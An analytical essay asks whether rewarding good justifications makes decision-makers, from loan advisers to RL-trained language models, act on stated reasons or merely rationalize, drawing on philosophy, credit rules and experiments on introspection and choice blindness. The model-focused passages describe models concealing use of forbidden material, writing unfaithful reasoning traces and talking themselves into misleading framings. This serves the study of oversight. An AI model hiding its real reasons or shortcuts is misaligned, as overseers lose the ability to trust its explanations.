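# Does rewarding justifiable decisions produce genuine reasons or skilled rationalization?

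## What it means for a stated reason to be the actual one

People often judge a decision partly by the reasons given for it. A bank may require its staff to explain every refusal, and a company that trains a language model can score the model's explanation along with its answer. A justification reward is the part of an agent's reward that depends on how good its stated reasons look to the grader. Supporters hope this reward will lead agents to make decisions on defensible grounds, while critics fear that agents will only get better at defending whatever they decide.

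Suppose a loan adviser turns down an application and writes that the applicant's income is too irregular to cover the repayments. A reviewer at the bank confirms that the income is irregular, agrees that this is a sound ground for refusal, and gives the letter a high mark, which raises the adviser's bonus. The adviser may have refused because of the income, or may have decided on seeing the applicant's address and then searched the file for a respectable reason. The letter and the bonus would be the same in both cases. The difference would show only in how the adviser handled another file, such as one with the same address but a steady salary. An adviser who cared about income would approve that loan, while one who cared about the address would refuse it and find a new ground, perhaps a short credit history.

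### Three senses of "reason"

The word "reason" can mean a consideration that would justify an act, a consideration that moved the agent to do it, or what the agent says when asked. Philosophers call the first a normative reason and the second a motivating reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it. But a corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. If she then tells the public that the tax will reduce child obesity, her statement is true and justifies the tax, but it isn't why she acted.

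Someone can have a good reason for an action but act for a different one, even without being corrupt. In an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Reasons for Action* (2009), Lancelot campaigns to save the rainforest in order to impress Guinevere. The campaign may be thoroughly worthwhile, but its worth doesn't help explain what he does.

The philosopher Donald Davidson described a harder case in 1963, in a passage that Speaks (2004) quotes and discusses in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*. A person can sincerely hold a reason for an act and perform the act, but not for that reason. Someone who vacuums early in the morning might believe both that there will be no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, yet act on only one of these beliefs. Davidson argued that the missing element is the "because" that connects a reason to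 an act, and that this "because" is causal, meaning that the reasons for which people act are causes of what they do. Some philosophers reject the causal reading. Experimenters have mostly worked with something like it, since they can vary a suspected cause.

An actual reason, in this causal sense, is any factor that influenced the decision, so that changing it would tend to change the decision. This is broader than what philosophers call a motivating reason, which is something the agent acted in light of. If an applicant's accent sways a loan adviser, it is an actual reason even if the adviser never thought of it as relevant to the loan.

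### When a stated reason is genuine

A stated reason is genuine if it influenced the decision and the agent left out nothing that influenced it more. The adviser who would have refused the applicant at any income fails the first condition. An adviser who gave the income a little weight and the address much more meets the first condition but fails the second, even though every word of the letter is true.

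American credit rules contain both conditions. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending, restated them in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). A lender's reasons for refusing credit must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and a lender that uses a scoring system may not omit any factor that was a principal reason. Ticking the nearest item on a standard form does not satisfy the rule if that item was not the factor used. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list, but the circular had only restated existing requirements.

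If the income and the address would each have been enough for a refusal, changing either one alone would not change the decision, and a single comparison would wrongly rule out both as reasons. The definition therefore refers to what would *tend* to change the decision, and the evidence has to come from many files in which the considerations vary separately. The second condition does not require a complete list of influences, because no letter could include every small one, and a letter that tried to would be of little use to the applicant.

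A stated reason can also influence someone who would not have acted on it without a reward. The later Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes someone who runs into a burning house to save a trapped child, but only in the expectation of praise and a reward. The child's danger did influence the rescuer, but it would be odd to call it the whole reason, since the rescuer would not have acted without the expected reward. An adviser could similarly attend to income only for as long as the bonus lasts. Another adviser might have learned from years of bonuses to attend to income, and now do so whether or not anybody is marking the letters. In that case the reward explains how the adviser acquired the reason, but the reason is now the adviser's own. A claim that justification rewards instil genuine reasons is most interesting if it means this lasting kind of change.

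### Lying and its neighbours

An adviser who knows that the address decided the matter but writes "irregular income" as the reason is lying. Most of the research concerns cases that don't involve lying.

Confabulation is giving a sincere but false account of one's reasons. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) takes the idea from neuropsychology, where some patients with brain lesions explain their own behaviour coherently and confidently, but wrongly. People without lesions also confabulate. In choice blindness, for instance, an experimenter secretly swaps what a person chose, and the person explains a choice they never made. The 2009 encyclopedia entry describes a vain man who picks a shop because it has a mirror, without realising that this is why. If asked, he might well give the shop's prices as his reason.

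Rationalization is building a case for a decision reached on other grounds, as when the adviser refuses on seeing the address and then searches the file for reasons. The adviser may or may not know they are doing this. A single letter can therefore be both a rationalization and a confabulation, because "rationalization" describes how the case was made and "confabulation" describes what its author believes about it.

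Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered toward a conclusion that the reasoner wanted beforehand. For example, an adviser who hopes to refuse reads the income figures more severely than in other files, and only then decides. Because the reasoning comes before the decision and contributes to it, the fault is much harder to see. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, take this sense from the psychologist Ziva Kunda and describe its usual signs as playing up the considerations in favour and playing down those against. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), however, in *Catching rationalization in the act*, apply "motivated reasoning" to a language model that rationalizes an answer fixed in advance, and so don't separate it from rationalization.

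### The same problem in a language model

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process produces a response. Training sets the model's internal numbers, which determine its policy, the rule by which it turns an input into a decision and a text.

Reinforcement learning is training by scores. The policy produces responses, a scorer grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the internal numbers so that responses like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, set out the mathematics. When the score comes only at the end of a response, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

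J(π) = E[R(x, y)],

where x is the prompt, y is the complete response, R is the score, and E is the average over the responses that the policy produces. R may be a fixed rule, such as a check that a sum comes out right. It may also be a reward model, a separate model that has learned to predict human preferences or some other measure of quality. Many models write out a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before the answer, and developers can score each step of it instead of waiting for the end.

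A justification reward makes part of R depend on the reasons that appear in y. The scorer is then in the same position as the bank's reviewer, because R is computed from the prompt and the text, without the network's internal computation that led from one to the other. Grading every step of the trace gives the scorer more text to read but no access to that computation.

Mirtaheri and Belkin's experiments show that a model's written reasoning may reveal little about why it gave its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with an added hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer A. A model that answers A may have followed the hint, or it may have chosen A without it. When the written reasoning does not mention the hint, a reader often cannot tell which happened.

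### Faithful and plausible explanations

Researchers who study explanations of machine decisions call an explanation plausible if it convinces its reader, which the reviewer could check, and faithful if it matches the causes of the decision, which the reviewer could not. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized their field for repeatedly confusing the two, and pointed out that an explanation can have either property without the other. The credit rules can produce explanations that are faithful but not very plausible. If a lender's system marked an applicant down for the age of a car, the lender must disclose that reason, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan.

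Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it. Anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation, so readers' ratings measure plausibility. Usefulness is also a poor guide to faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with these explanations than without them, because the sensible-looking ones accompany right answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system decided.

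This argument applies to justification rewards because a scorer who sees only the justification can judge only how plausible it is, however firmly the instructions ask for honesty. The justifications may still be faithful, but the score does not measure whether they are.

Later work has kept the distinction and added doubts about measurement. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, judge language models' explanations of themselves to be highly plausible but questionably faithful, partly because a model generates the explanation by the same process as the answer, with no separate access to how that process ran. They also criticize the standard tests of faithfulness, since a model may change its answer when a comma is missing. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) likewise treats every existing measure as a proxy,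 with results that can vary between tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg had already recommended asking how faithful an explanation is, and on which inputs, instead of whether it is faithful, because any explanation simplifies and so departs from the process it describes on some inputs.

Even an explanation that does well by this measure can mislead if the reasoning was motivated. Suppose the adviser who hoped to refuse keeps an honest diary of every thought, noting that the income dipped in March, the guarantor is elderly and the rent seems high. Each of these thoughts occurred and influenced the decision, so the diary is an accurate record of the steps. But a reader would conclude that the file was weak, because the diary doesn't show the wish that called up these thoughts and kept others away, such as the eleven months in which the income did not dip. Howe and Carroll write that a model's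 trace could likewise be a perfectly faithful record and still mislead if the recorded reasoning was itself motivated. In terms of the two conditions, the diary includes real influences but omits a weightier one. Whether it is faithful depends on whether the word covers only the steps or also what drove them.

*Trilemma* (2026), a study of AI agents that have to choose between honesty, keeping a confidence and finishing a task, includes a reasoning trace of this kind. Two employees have privately refused to work with a third, and an agent considers saying publicly that one of them is well suited to a different task. The agent first notes that this would be a contradiction, then concludes that the framing is truthful or defensible, though no new fact has come up in between. Someone who read only the last line of the trace would see no sign of the earlier doubt.

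### What a justification reward might do

Rewarding justifiable decisions may lead the decider to act on the reasons it gives. American courts have hoped the credit rules would work this way. According to a passage quoted in the CFPB circular, lenders who know they must explain their decisions will "effectively be discouraged" from discriminating. Plausibly, an adviser who will have to write about income saves effort by deciding on income in the first place. Language models' explanations also carry some information about their behaviour. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), seeing a model's explanations improved other models' predictions of its behaviour by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, though even for the best models the explanations corrected only about a third of the wrong predictions. The result concerns finished models, so it cannot show that rewarding justifications would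 raise that share.

Another answer is that the reward trains advocacy. An agent can score higher by deciding better or by arguing better, and training will improve its arguing if that is easier to improve. Howe and Carroll found that models' justifications grew more strained during reinforcement learning. One model reasoned that a racist essay would do good by making people angry enough to fight racism. This supports the advocacy view less than it seems to, because the experiment rewarded the behaviour, not the justifications. The strained reasoning appeared when later instructions forbade what training had taught. Advocacy can evidently arise without a reward for justification, but the experiment doesn't show how much such a reward would add. Herrewijnen and colleagues are not very worried about advocacy itself. They want people to treat a model's explanations as arguments to weigh for themselves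 rather than as reports of how it reached its answer.

The effect may also depend on identifiable conditions, in which case both camps are right about different arrangements. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used a separate method to estimate which words in an input had driven a model's answer, then trained models on explanations built from those words. The models' explanations became more faithful, with some signs that the improvement carried over to tasks outside the training. This training targeted an estimate of the actual reason, whereas a justification reward targets a reader's approval, and that difference may matter more than whether models are trained on explanations at all. Other conditions that may matter are whether the agent knows before deciding that it will have to justify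 itself, and whether it is ever penalized for leaving out a reason. The bank could change some of these conditions without changing the bonus. If reviewers had the adviser's files for the whole year instead of a single letter, they could check what happened to other applicants with irregular incomes, rather than only judge whether irregular income is a good ground for refusal.

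## Theory: what a reward for good justifications selects for

Because a scorer sees only decisions and texts, it must give identical letters identical marks, whatever led to them.

### Equal rewards for different causes

Divide a response into a decision a and a justification e. A policy π then earns an average reward of

J(π) = E[ Σ π(a, e | x) R(x, a, e) ],

where the sum covers every possible pair of decision and justification, and E is the average over the training prompts x. The network's internal computation enters this formula only through π(a, e | x), the probability of each pair. Two networks that give every pair the same probability on every training prompt therefore earn the same reward, even if one decides on income and the other on the address. Nothing here depends on R, so a stricter scorer lowers both totals equally. The same holds if the scorer grades every step of a reasoning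 trace. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, make this argument about reward models and note that it applies equally to human judges.

The argument has one weakness. Because the two networks act on different reasons, they must decide some file differently, such as one with the same address and a steady salary. If training includes files like that, the part of the reward that depends on outcomes may distinguish the networks. The justification part, J, often won't, because it averages scores that each concern a single response. A network that refuses everyone from one district can earn full marks on every letter by finding a respectable ground in each file. Someone who compared the letters would see the pattern, but J includes no such comparison.

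### Three policies and an audit

A forbidden shortcut is often tempting because it leads to correct decisions. Suppose a bank forbids its advisers to consider addresses, although addresses predict repayment well in its district. The reward is 1 for a correct decision plus half the justification score, which runs from 0 to 1. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Policy | Correct decisions | Justification score | Outcome reward alone | Total reward |
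|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decides on the criteria it states | 80% | 0.9 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Uses the address and hides it | 95% | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.40 |
| Uses the address and says so | 95% | 0.2 | 0.95 | 1.05 |

Under a reward for outcomes alone, a policy earns the same whether it hides its use of the address or admits it. With the justification reward, hiding it earns 0.35 more, because the scorer gives the admission a lower score. The justification reward also makes honest use of the criteria earn more than open use of the address, which earns more under the outcome reward alone. The justification reward would therefore do what its supporters hope if concealment were impossible.

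Giving justifications more weight does not help. The policy that secretly uses the address and the policy that follows the criteria have the same justification score, so the gap between their rewards stays at 0.15 whatever the weight. But the advantage of hiding the use of the address over admitting it grows in proportion to the weight. The bank could tell its scorer to stop marking down justifications that admit using the address. That would remove the incentive to conceal, but then nothing in the reward would discourage using the address.

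Ferreira and colleagues found the same ordering in real scores. They gave language models algebra problems and a "math book" containing the solutions, with an instruction not to use the solutions. A widely available reward model scored correct answers above wrong ones, whether or not the response disclosed using the book. Among correct answers, it scored those that disclosed using the book lower than those that did not. Some of the answers without a disclosure may have been worked out without the book, but the reward model had no information to distinguish them. Training on such scores mostly widened the gap between how often the models used the forbidden material and how often they disclosed it.

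If an audit catches hidden use of the address with probability q and subtracts 1 from the reward each time it does, hiding the address earns 1.40 − q on average. Honest use of the criteria then earns more when q exceeds 0.15. In general, the probability of detection must exceed the shortcut's advantage in accuracy divided by the penalty, so doubling the penalty halves the detection rate needed. If the audit also wrongly penalizes honest responses with probability f, the condition becomes q − f > 0.15.

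This condition rules out an audit that only rereads the letters. If the honest and dishonest policies write the same letters, a reader must flag both equally often, so q equals f and the audit achieves nothing. A useful audit needs other evidence, such as what the policy decides when the auditor changes only the address in the file.

### When the shortcut brings no advantage

If the address predicts repayment no better than the permitted criteria, the hidden shortcut is also right 80% of the time and both policies earn 1.25. Any audit that flags dishonest responses more often than honest ones would then make the honest policy earn more. Without such an audit, the reward favors neither policy, so something else determines which one emerges.

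Ease of learning may help determine which policy training produces. Training can only reinforce what a model already does some of the time, and a policy that reads one line of the file may appear sooner than one that weighs twelve months of income. The training algorithm also matters. In a common form of reinforcement learning, it samples several responses to a prompt, compares each score with the group's average, and makes every token of an above-average response more likely, applying the same factor to the reasoning as to the answer. Reasoning that accompanied a good answer without producing it therefore receives as much reinforcement as reasoning that did produce it. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) applied a flawed reward to answers alone. The reasoning traces mostly continued to discuss the stated task, while the answers were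 the ones the flawed reward favored.

The other candidate is whether the model computes its decision through the text. If a problem is too hard to solve without writing out intermediate steps, changing those steps would change the answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* argues that training in effect searches for the reasoning that is most useful for reaching a high-reward answer, which ties the trace to the decision, unlike a letter written afterwards. But the argument also assumes that the model isn't punished for what it writes in the trace. Rewarding the trace for good justifications removes that condition, because the text then has to please a reader as well as help solve the problem. And for an easy decision, such as refusing everyone from one district, the model may not need the text.

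### When defensibility becomes the reason

A policy might also choose whichever decision it can defend best. Its stated reasons would then be largely genuine. If the applicant's income became steady, a refusal would be harder to defend and the policy would approve the loan, so income does influence the decision. The letter omits only that income counted because the scorer accepts it as a reason. As with the rescuer who wanted a reward, it is debatable whether that omission matters, and the answer may depend on whether the policy would still consider income without the scorer.

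The decisions themselves may be worse. An experienced adviser might rightly expect a seasonal worker to repay, based on many small signs that would look weak in a letter. A policy that favors defensible decisions would refuse the loan. Suppose this policy is right 75% of the time and earns a perfect justification score. Its total is 0.75 + 0.50 = 1.25, the same as for honest use of the criteria, and it would score higher if justifications counted for more than half a point. An audit for hidden shortcuts would not catch this policy, because it has none.

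People sometimes seem to choose an option because it is easy to justify. Mercier and Sperber argued in *Why do humans reason?* (2011) that the main function of human reasoning is to produce arguments that persuade others and to evaluate the arguments others produce. Producing arguments helps speakers convince listeners who won't simply trust them, and evaluating arguments helps protect listeners from being misled. On this theory, people who may have to defend a decision start looking for arguments in advance. When intuition gives them little guidance, they choose the option they can most easily find arguments for, whether or not it is the best one.

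The most telling evidence they review comes from Tversky and Shafir, who asked people to imagine that they had just played a gamble with equal chances of winning $200 and losing $100, and whether they would play it again. Most accepted if they knew they had won, and most accepted if they knew they had lost, but most declined if they did not yet know the result. A winner can reason that they are risking only part of their winnings, and a loser can reason that they have a chance to recover, but someone who doesn't know the result can use neither reason. When the experimenters changed the problem so that the same reason for accepting applied either way, knowing the result made no difference. Because changing the available justification changed the choice, the justification was an actual reason for it.

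Hsee's experiment with chocolates fits the theory but is less decisive. In it, 68% of participants chose a large cockroach-shaped chocolate over a small heart-shaped one worth a quarter as much, though 54% thought they would enjoy the heart more. Mercier and Sperber's explanation is that size and price, unlike disgust, are respectable reasons for a choice. But some participants may have wanted more chocolate or planned to give it away. Shoppers often choose a middle option (the compromise effect), and studies of this raise the same question of whether people choose an option because it is easy to defend.

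The evolutionary part of the theory is harder to test and matters less here. Reasoning could have evolved for argument and still be useful for solitary thought, and Mercier and Sperber allow that it has other benefits. Their claim that people mostly look for arguments on their own side bears more directly on rewards. Koriat and colleagues asked people general-knowledge questions and then had some of them list reasons for their answers. These people were as overconfident as those who listed nothing, apparently because they had already thought of supporting reasons unprompted. People who had to list reasons against their answers became much less overconfident. Rewarding supporting reasons may therefore encourage something people already do, while rewarding good objections to their own decisions would encourage something they tend to leave out.

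### Wanting a conclusion and needing an argument for it

People may instead want a particular conclusion before they look for arguments. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where the person wants a particular answer. People with directional goals try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they give up the conclusion if they can't. Their search is biased because they recall and combine beliefs that support the conclusion, without noticing that they would have recalled different ones if they had wanted a different conclusion. Kunda, borrowing a phrase from earlier researchers, calls the result an "illusion of objectivity".

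One study in Kunda's review shows both the bias and its limits. Heavy and light consumers of caffeine read research that either linked caffeine to a disease or suggested that caffeine protected against the disease. Readers whose habits the findings threatened were less persuaded and rated the methods as less sound. They still recognized the stronger parts of the method as stronger, but rated them lower than other readers did. A demanding scorer might limit the loan adviser in a similar way, by ruling out refusals that no reasonable case could support. But in the many files where a reasonable case could be made either way, the adviser's preference would still determine the decision.

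A reward could also produce this bias in an agent that started with no wish for a particular conclusion. *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, a speculative essay, argues that a visual system trained on pleasant experiences would learn not to see lions, so vision must be largely insulated from that kind of reward. Inquiry is less insulated because it includes actions, such as opening a budgeting program, that people can learn to avoid when the results are unpleasant. By the same logic, an adviser whose bonus falls whenever a letter addresses awkward facts might learn not to request the documents that contain them. The adviser's letters could then report everything the adviser considered and still omit those facts.

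Critics had long objected that apparent cases of motivated reasoning can be explained without a motive. For example, people who succeed more often than they fail may sensibly blame a failure on circumstances. Kunda answers with experiments in which people freely argue against their own opinions and then shift their opinions to match. The shift disappears if they have taken a tranquilizer, and weakens if they attribute their unease to something else, such as a pill. It is hard to see why a purely intellectual inference would depend on unease. The experiments are better evidence for the role of motivation than for the biased search, for which Kunda concedes that the evidence is mostly indirect.

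### Reasons that arrive after the judgment

*The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) gives reasoning an even smaller role. In its social intuitionist model, a moral judgment usually comes from a quick feeling of approval or disapproval, and reasoning follows when somebody asks for an explanation. The person then reasons like a lawyer building a case rather than a judge searching for the truth. Haidt's best-known illustration is a story about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and come to no harm. Most people immediately condemn it. They mention inbreeding, then remember the contraception and suggest emotional damage, which the story also rules out. Many eventually admit that they can't explain their judgment, but they don't change it.

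People kept their judgment after their reasons were rejected, which is good evidence that it did not depend on those reasons but weaker evidence that it depended on no reasons at all. They might have been applying a well-grounded general rule against incest, which one harmless exception does not refute. Haidt also found that people's emotional reactions to offensive but harmless acts predicted their judgments better than their beliefs about harm did. This is a correlation, and Haidt criticizes rival studies for inferring causation from correlations.

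Haidt's model is less sweeping than the lawyer comparison suggests, and he presents it as a plausible alternative rather than an established fact. Four of its six links describe the usual process: intuition produces a judgment, reasoning defends it, the argument may stir new intuitions in someone else, and other people's judgments also have an influence. In the two rarer links, private reasoning overrides an intuition or private reflection brings up a new one. Haidt expects reasoning to override intuition mainly when the first intuition is weak and the person has attention to spare. Mercier and Sperber likewise expect arguments to settle decisions where intuitions are weak. If both accounts are right, rewarding justifications is most likely to produce genuine reasons in cases that provoke no strong first reaction.

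Reasoning after the fact can also make a judgment worse. In an experiment by Valdesolo and DeSteno, which Mercier and Sperber describe, participants chose between a short, enjoyable task and a long, hard one, and someone else got the other task. Those who took the easy task rated their own conduct as fairer than the people left with the hard task rated it. The difference disappeared when participants had to make the judgment while mentally occupied with something else. Apparently, those who took the easy task first judged themselves impartially, then reasoned their way to an excuse.

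A reason can be true even if the person thinks of it after making the decision. Repeated reasoning can turn into habit, so an adviser who has weighed incomes for twenty years may refuse an application at a glance and only later explain the refusal by the applicant's income. If the income prompted the refusal, the explanation is correct.

### Whether invented reasons can become real

A false explanation of one decision might become true of later ones. Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, argues that people who rationalize an action often adopt the beliefs and desires they invented to explain it. Cushman thinks this is useful because instincts, habits and social norms contain information that conscious reasoning lacks. In Fiji, for example, custom forbids pregnant and nursing women to eat certain kinds of seafood, most of which are toxic. A woman may follow the custom only because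 others do. If she tells herself she avoided the fish because it is dangerous, she is wrong about her reason, but she has acquired a true belief and may now keep the fish away from her baby and sick relatives too.

Such inventions need some discipline, since someone who recoils from a snake could equally conclude that snakes shoot crossbows. Cushman suggests that people roughly follow the rule

P(belief | action) ∝ P(action | belief) × P(belief),

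which favours beliefs that would explain the action and were plausible to begin with. The rule helps only if the action was a good one. Someone who wants a cookie from the kitchen but walks into the living room by mistake gains nothing by deciding that the cookies must be there. An adviser whose dislike of an address is mere prejudice would likewise build new beliefs on a bad foundation.

There is some evidence that choices reshape later preferences. After choosing between two things they value about equally, such as a toaster and a radio, people rate the chosen one higher and pick it more often in future. But the first choice may only have revealed a slight preference that the ratings missed. To rule this out, Sharot and colleagues tricked people into believing they had made a subliminal choice between holiday destinations. People who thought they had chosen Greece came to like it more.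 This shows a change in liking, but it doesn't show that a particular reason, once stated, guides later conduct.

Stafford, in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, disputes the strength of the evidence for rationalization. Other replies accept that people rationalize but give it a different purpose. Van Bavel and colleagues, whom Cushman answers, argue that it binds groups together and often distorts the truth. Levy suggests that it makes people predictable and so easier to cooperate with. Levy's account gives another way for stated reasons to become actual ones, because an adviser whose colleagues remember last month's letter about irregular income has some reason to treat the next such case the same way. A scorer who marks each letter separately and then forgets it gives the adviser no such reason to be consistent.

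Cushman's theory explains how someone might gain a reason, but it doesn't imply that the old cause goes away. After writing many letters about income, the adviser may genuinely weigh income and still react to the address. A language model's stated reason can similarly influence its later decisions within a conversation, because the reason remains in the text the model uses to compute its next words. For the reason to affect other conversations, training would have to change how the model decides as well as what it writes.

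## Experiments on whether people know why they chose

Haidt and Cushman both assume that people often give reasons that did not cause their choices. This is hard to check in a real case because the researcher has to know what caused the choice without relying on the person's own account. Some psychologists have varied a suspected influence across many people and then checked whether their explanations mentioned it. Others have secretly swapped what a person chose for something else and then asked the person to explain the choice.

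### Four identical pairs of stockings

In the best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) used a supposed consumer survey at a table in a shop to ask 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position might have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it, usually looking worried that they had misunderstood the question or that the interviewer was mad.

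Nisbett and Wilson found this effect by accident. They had tried and failed to sway shoppers by changing how the garments smelled, but position mattered, both in this study and among 378 people who compared four different nightgowns. Nisbett and Wilson guessed that shoppers favour what they see last because they are used to looking around before deciding.

Position was a reason in the causal sense, because moving a pair to the right made people more likely to choose it. But the experiment shows this only for the group. About a quarter of the shoppers would presumably have chosen the rightmost pair even if position had made no difference, and the results don't show which shoppers position influenced.

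In another of their experiments, 81 students memorized pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later named the first example that came to mind of various categories, such as detergents. Learning the relevant pair doubled the average frequency of the expected answer (Tide, in the case of "ocean" and "moon") from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. When the experimenters asked directly whether the pairs had affected their answers, about a third of the students said they probably had. These admissions look like guesses, because for some answers many more students reported an influence than the pairs could have influenced, and for others nobody reported one.

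People also said they were influenced by things that had no effect on them. In one experiment, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had added to the impact.

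### Explaining oneself as an outsider would

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for their reasons judge what would plausibly cause such a decision, using theories that most people around them share, rather than looking back at how they decided. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the guests may have asked themselves why people enjoy parties, and then checked that their worst enemies weren't there. The answer may well be true, but on this account somebody who had only heard about the party could also have given it.

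Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows that tested this prediction. Women read a long file about an applicant for a counselling job at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five facts: whether the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each fact had influenced each rating. The experimenters measured the actual influence by comparing the average ratings of readers who were given the fact with those of readers who weren't. Another group, who never saw the file, guessed how such facts would affect their judgment.

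In the table, a correlation of 1 means two sets of figures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Quality rated | Readers' explanations and outsiders' guesses | Readers' explanations and actual influence |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers explained their ratings of intelligence very accurately, but so did the outsiders, whose guesses correlated 0.98 with the actual influence. For the other three qualities, both groups were wrong in much the same way. Nisbett and Wilson explain the difference by arguing that everyone knows good grades are a sign of intelligence, whereas people have no common theory that they will rate someone more favourably if they expect to meet her.

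Each correlation is calculated from averages for only five facts, so the exact figures mean little. The averages could also hide individual readers who knew what had swayed them. Even so, it is hard to see why the readers' explanations would resemble outsiders' guesses so closely if the readers were drawing on private knowledge. Nisbett and Wilson propose counting an accurate explanation as evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. By that standard, a loan adviser who correctly gives "irregular income" as the reason has shown no self-knowledge if any banker would have said the same after reading a summary of the file.

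### Objections to the early experiments

Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. But most of the influences they expected to work had no effect, and their own predictions were no better than the participants' explanations. They also allowed that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that people in some of the experiments might have been right that something else mattered more. Their experiments did not rule out that people could report their reasons accurately under other conditions, for instance if an experimenter interrupted them during a decision or trained them to pay attention to it.

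The stockings task was also odd because shoppers had to say which of four identical products was best, so they had no good reason available. The experiment may therefore reveal little about choices between things that differ. The direction of the effect is also unreliable. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* lists several studies in which people preferred items in the middle of a row.

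The shoppers may also have been partly right. Suppose a shopper examined the pairs from left to right, and the last pair actually felt smoother to her because she was ready to choose by the time she reached it. The pair's position would then have influenced her impression of smoothness, and that impression would have influenced her choice, so her explanation would be incomplete but not invented.

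Later researchers tried to settle the matter by refining the comparison between participants and outsiders, but this work soon stalled, according to Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*. They quote the psychologist White, who concluded in 1987 that nobody could test the original claim because nobody could say what "introspective access" was or how it should affect accuracy. Participants and outsiders might reach the same answer in different ways. For example, someone who remembers why they rated an applicant as intelligent will still agree with an outsider if the real reason was the obvious one.

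### The card trick

Choice blindness experiments avoid part of this difficulty, because the experimenter knows what each person chose and can hand them something else. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked 120 people, some of them students, to pick the more attractive face in each of 15 pairs of photographs of women. The participants knew that the experimenter would sometimes ask for their reasons, but not when.

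For most pairs the experimenter did nothing unusual. For three of them, the experimenter performed a card trick:

1. The experimenter held up two photographs, with a card showing the opposite face hidden behind each.
2. The participant pointed to the preferred face.
3. The experimenter laid the photographs face down and slid the hidden card across the table, covering the original photograph with a sleeve.
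4. The participant picked up the card, which now showed the rejected face, and explained the choice.

The face was out of sight for about two seconds. Each participant had two seconds, five seconds or unlimited time to choose. The researchers left out two people who saw through the trick because the experimenter performed it badly, and analysed 354 swaps among the rest. Participants noticed 46 of these (13%) at the time. Even those who had unlimited time and saw less similar faces noticed no more than 27%.

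Afterwards an interviewer asked increasingly pointed questions, beginning with what participants thought of the experiment and whether anything had seemed odd. The interviewer then revealed the swaps, and participants who said they had noticed something could sort through the photographs and pick out the ones they suspected. Participants noticed no more than 26% of the swaps, counting every kind of detection. Asking whether anything had seemed odd would have added only one detection to those made during the task. When the interviewer described such an experiment hypothetically, 84% of the people who had noticed nothing said they would have noticed the swaps.

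Participants' explanations of the swapped faces were about as long, detailed, emotional and confident as those of faces they had chosen. They questioned their own motives slightly more often after a swap, but still in only 5% of those explanations. Some cited features that only the rejected face had, so a preference for those features could not have led to their choice. For example, a person who had chosen a blonde woman might say they had picked her for her dark hair.

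Other explanations reflected the original choice, as when someone praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph. Many more would fit either face, such as that she looked nice, and could have been true accounts of the original choice. The clearest evidence of confabulation therefore comes from explanations in which people named a distinctive feature of the wrong face. The researchers counted these only when all three independent raters agreed.

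### The language of real and swapped choices

If people remember the reasons for real choices but have to make up reasons for swapped ones, the difference might show in their language. In 2006 Johansson and colleagues looked for it in new recordings. Eighty people chose between faces, again with three swaps each. They either gave a short explanation or talked for up to a minute while the experimenter nodded and asked what else they had thought of. After removing some bad recordings and the swaps that people noticed, the researchers had 228 explanations of real choices and 163 of swapped ones.

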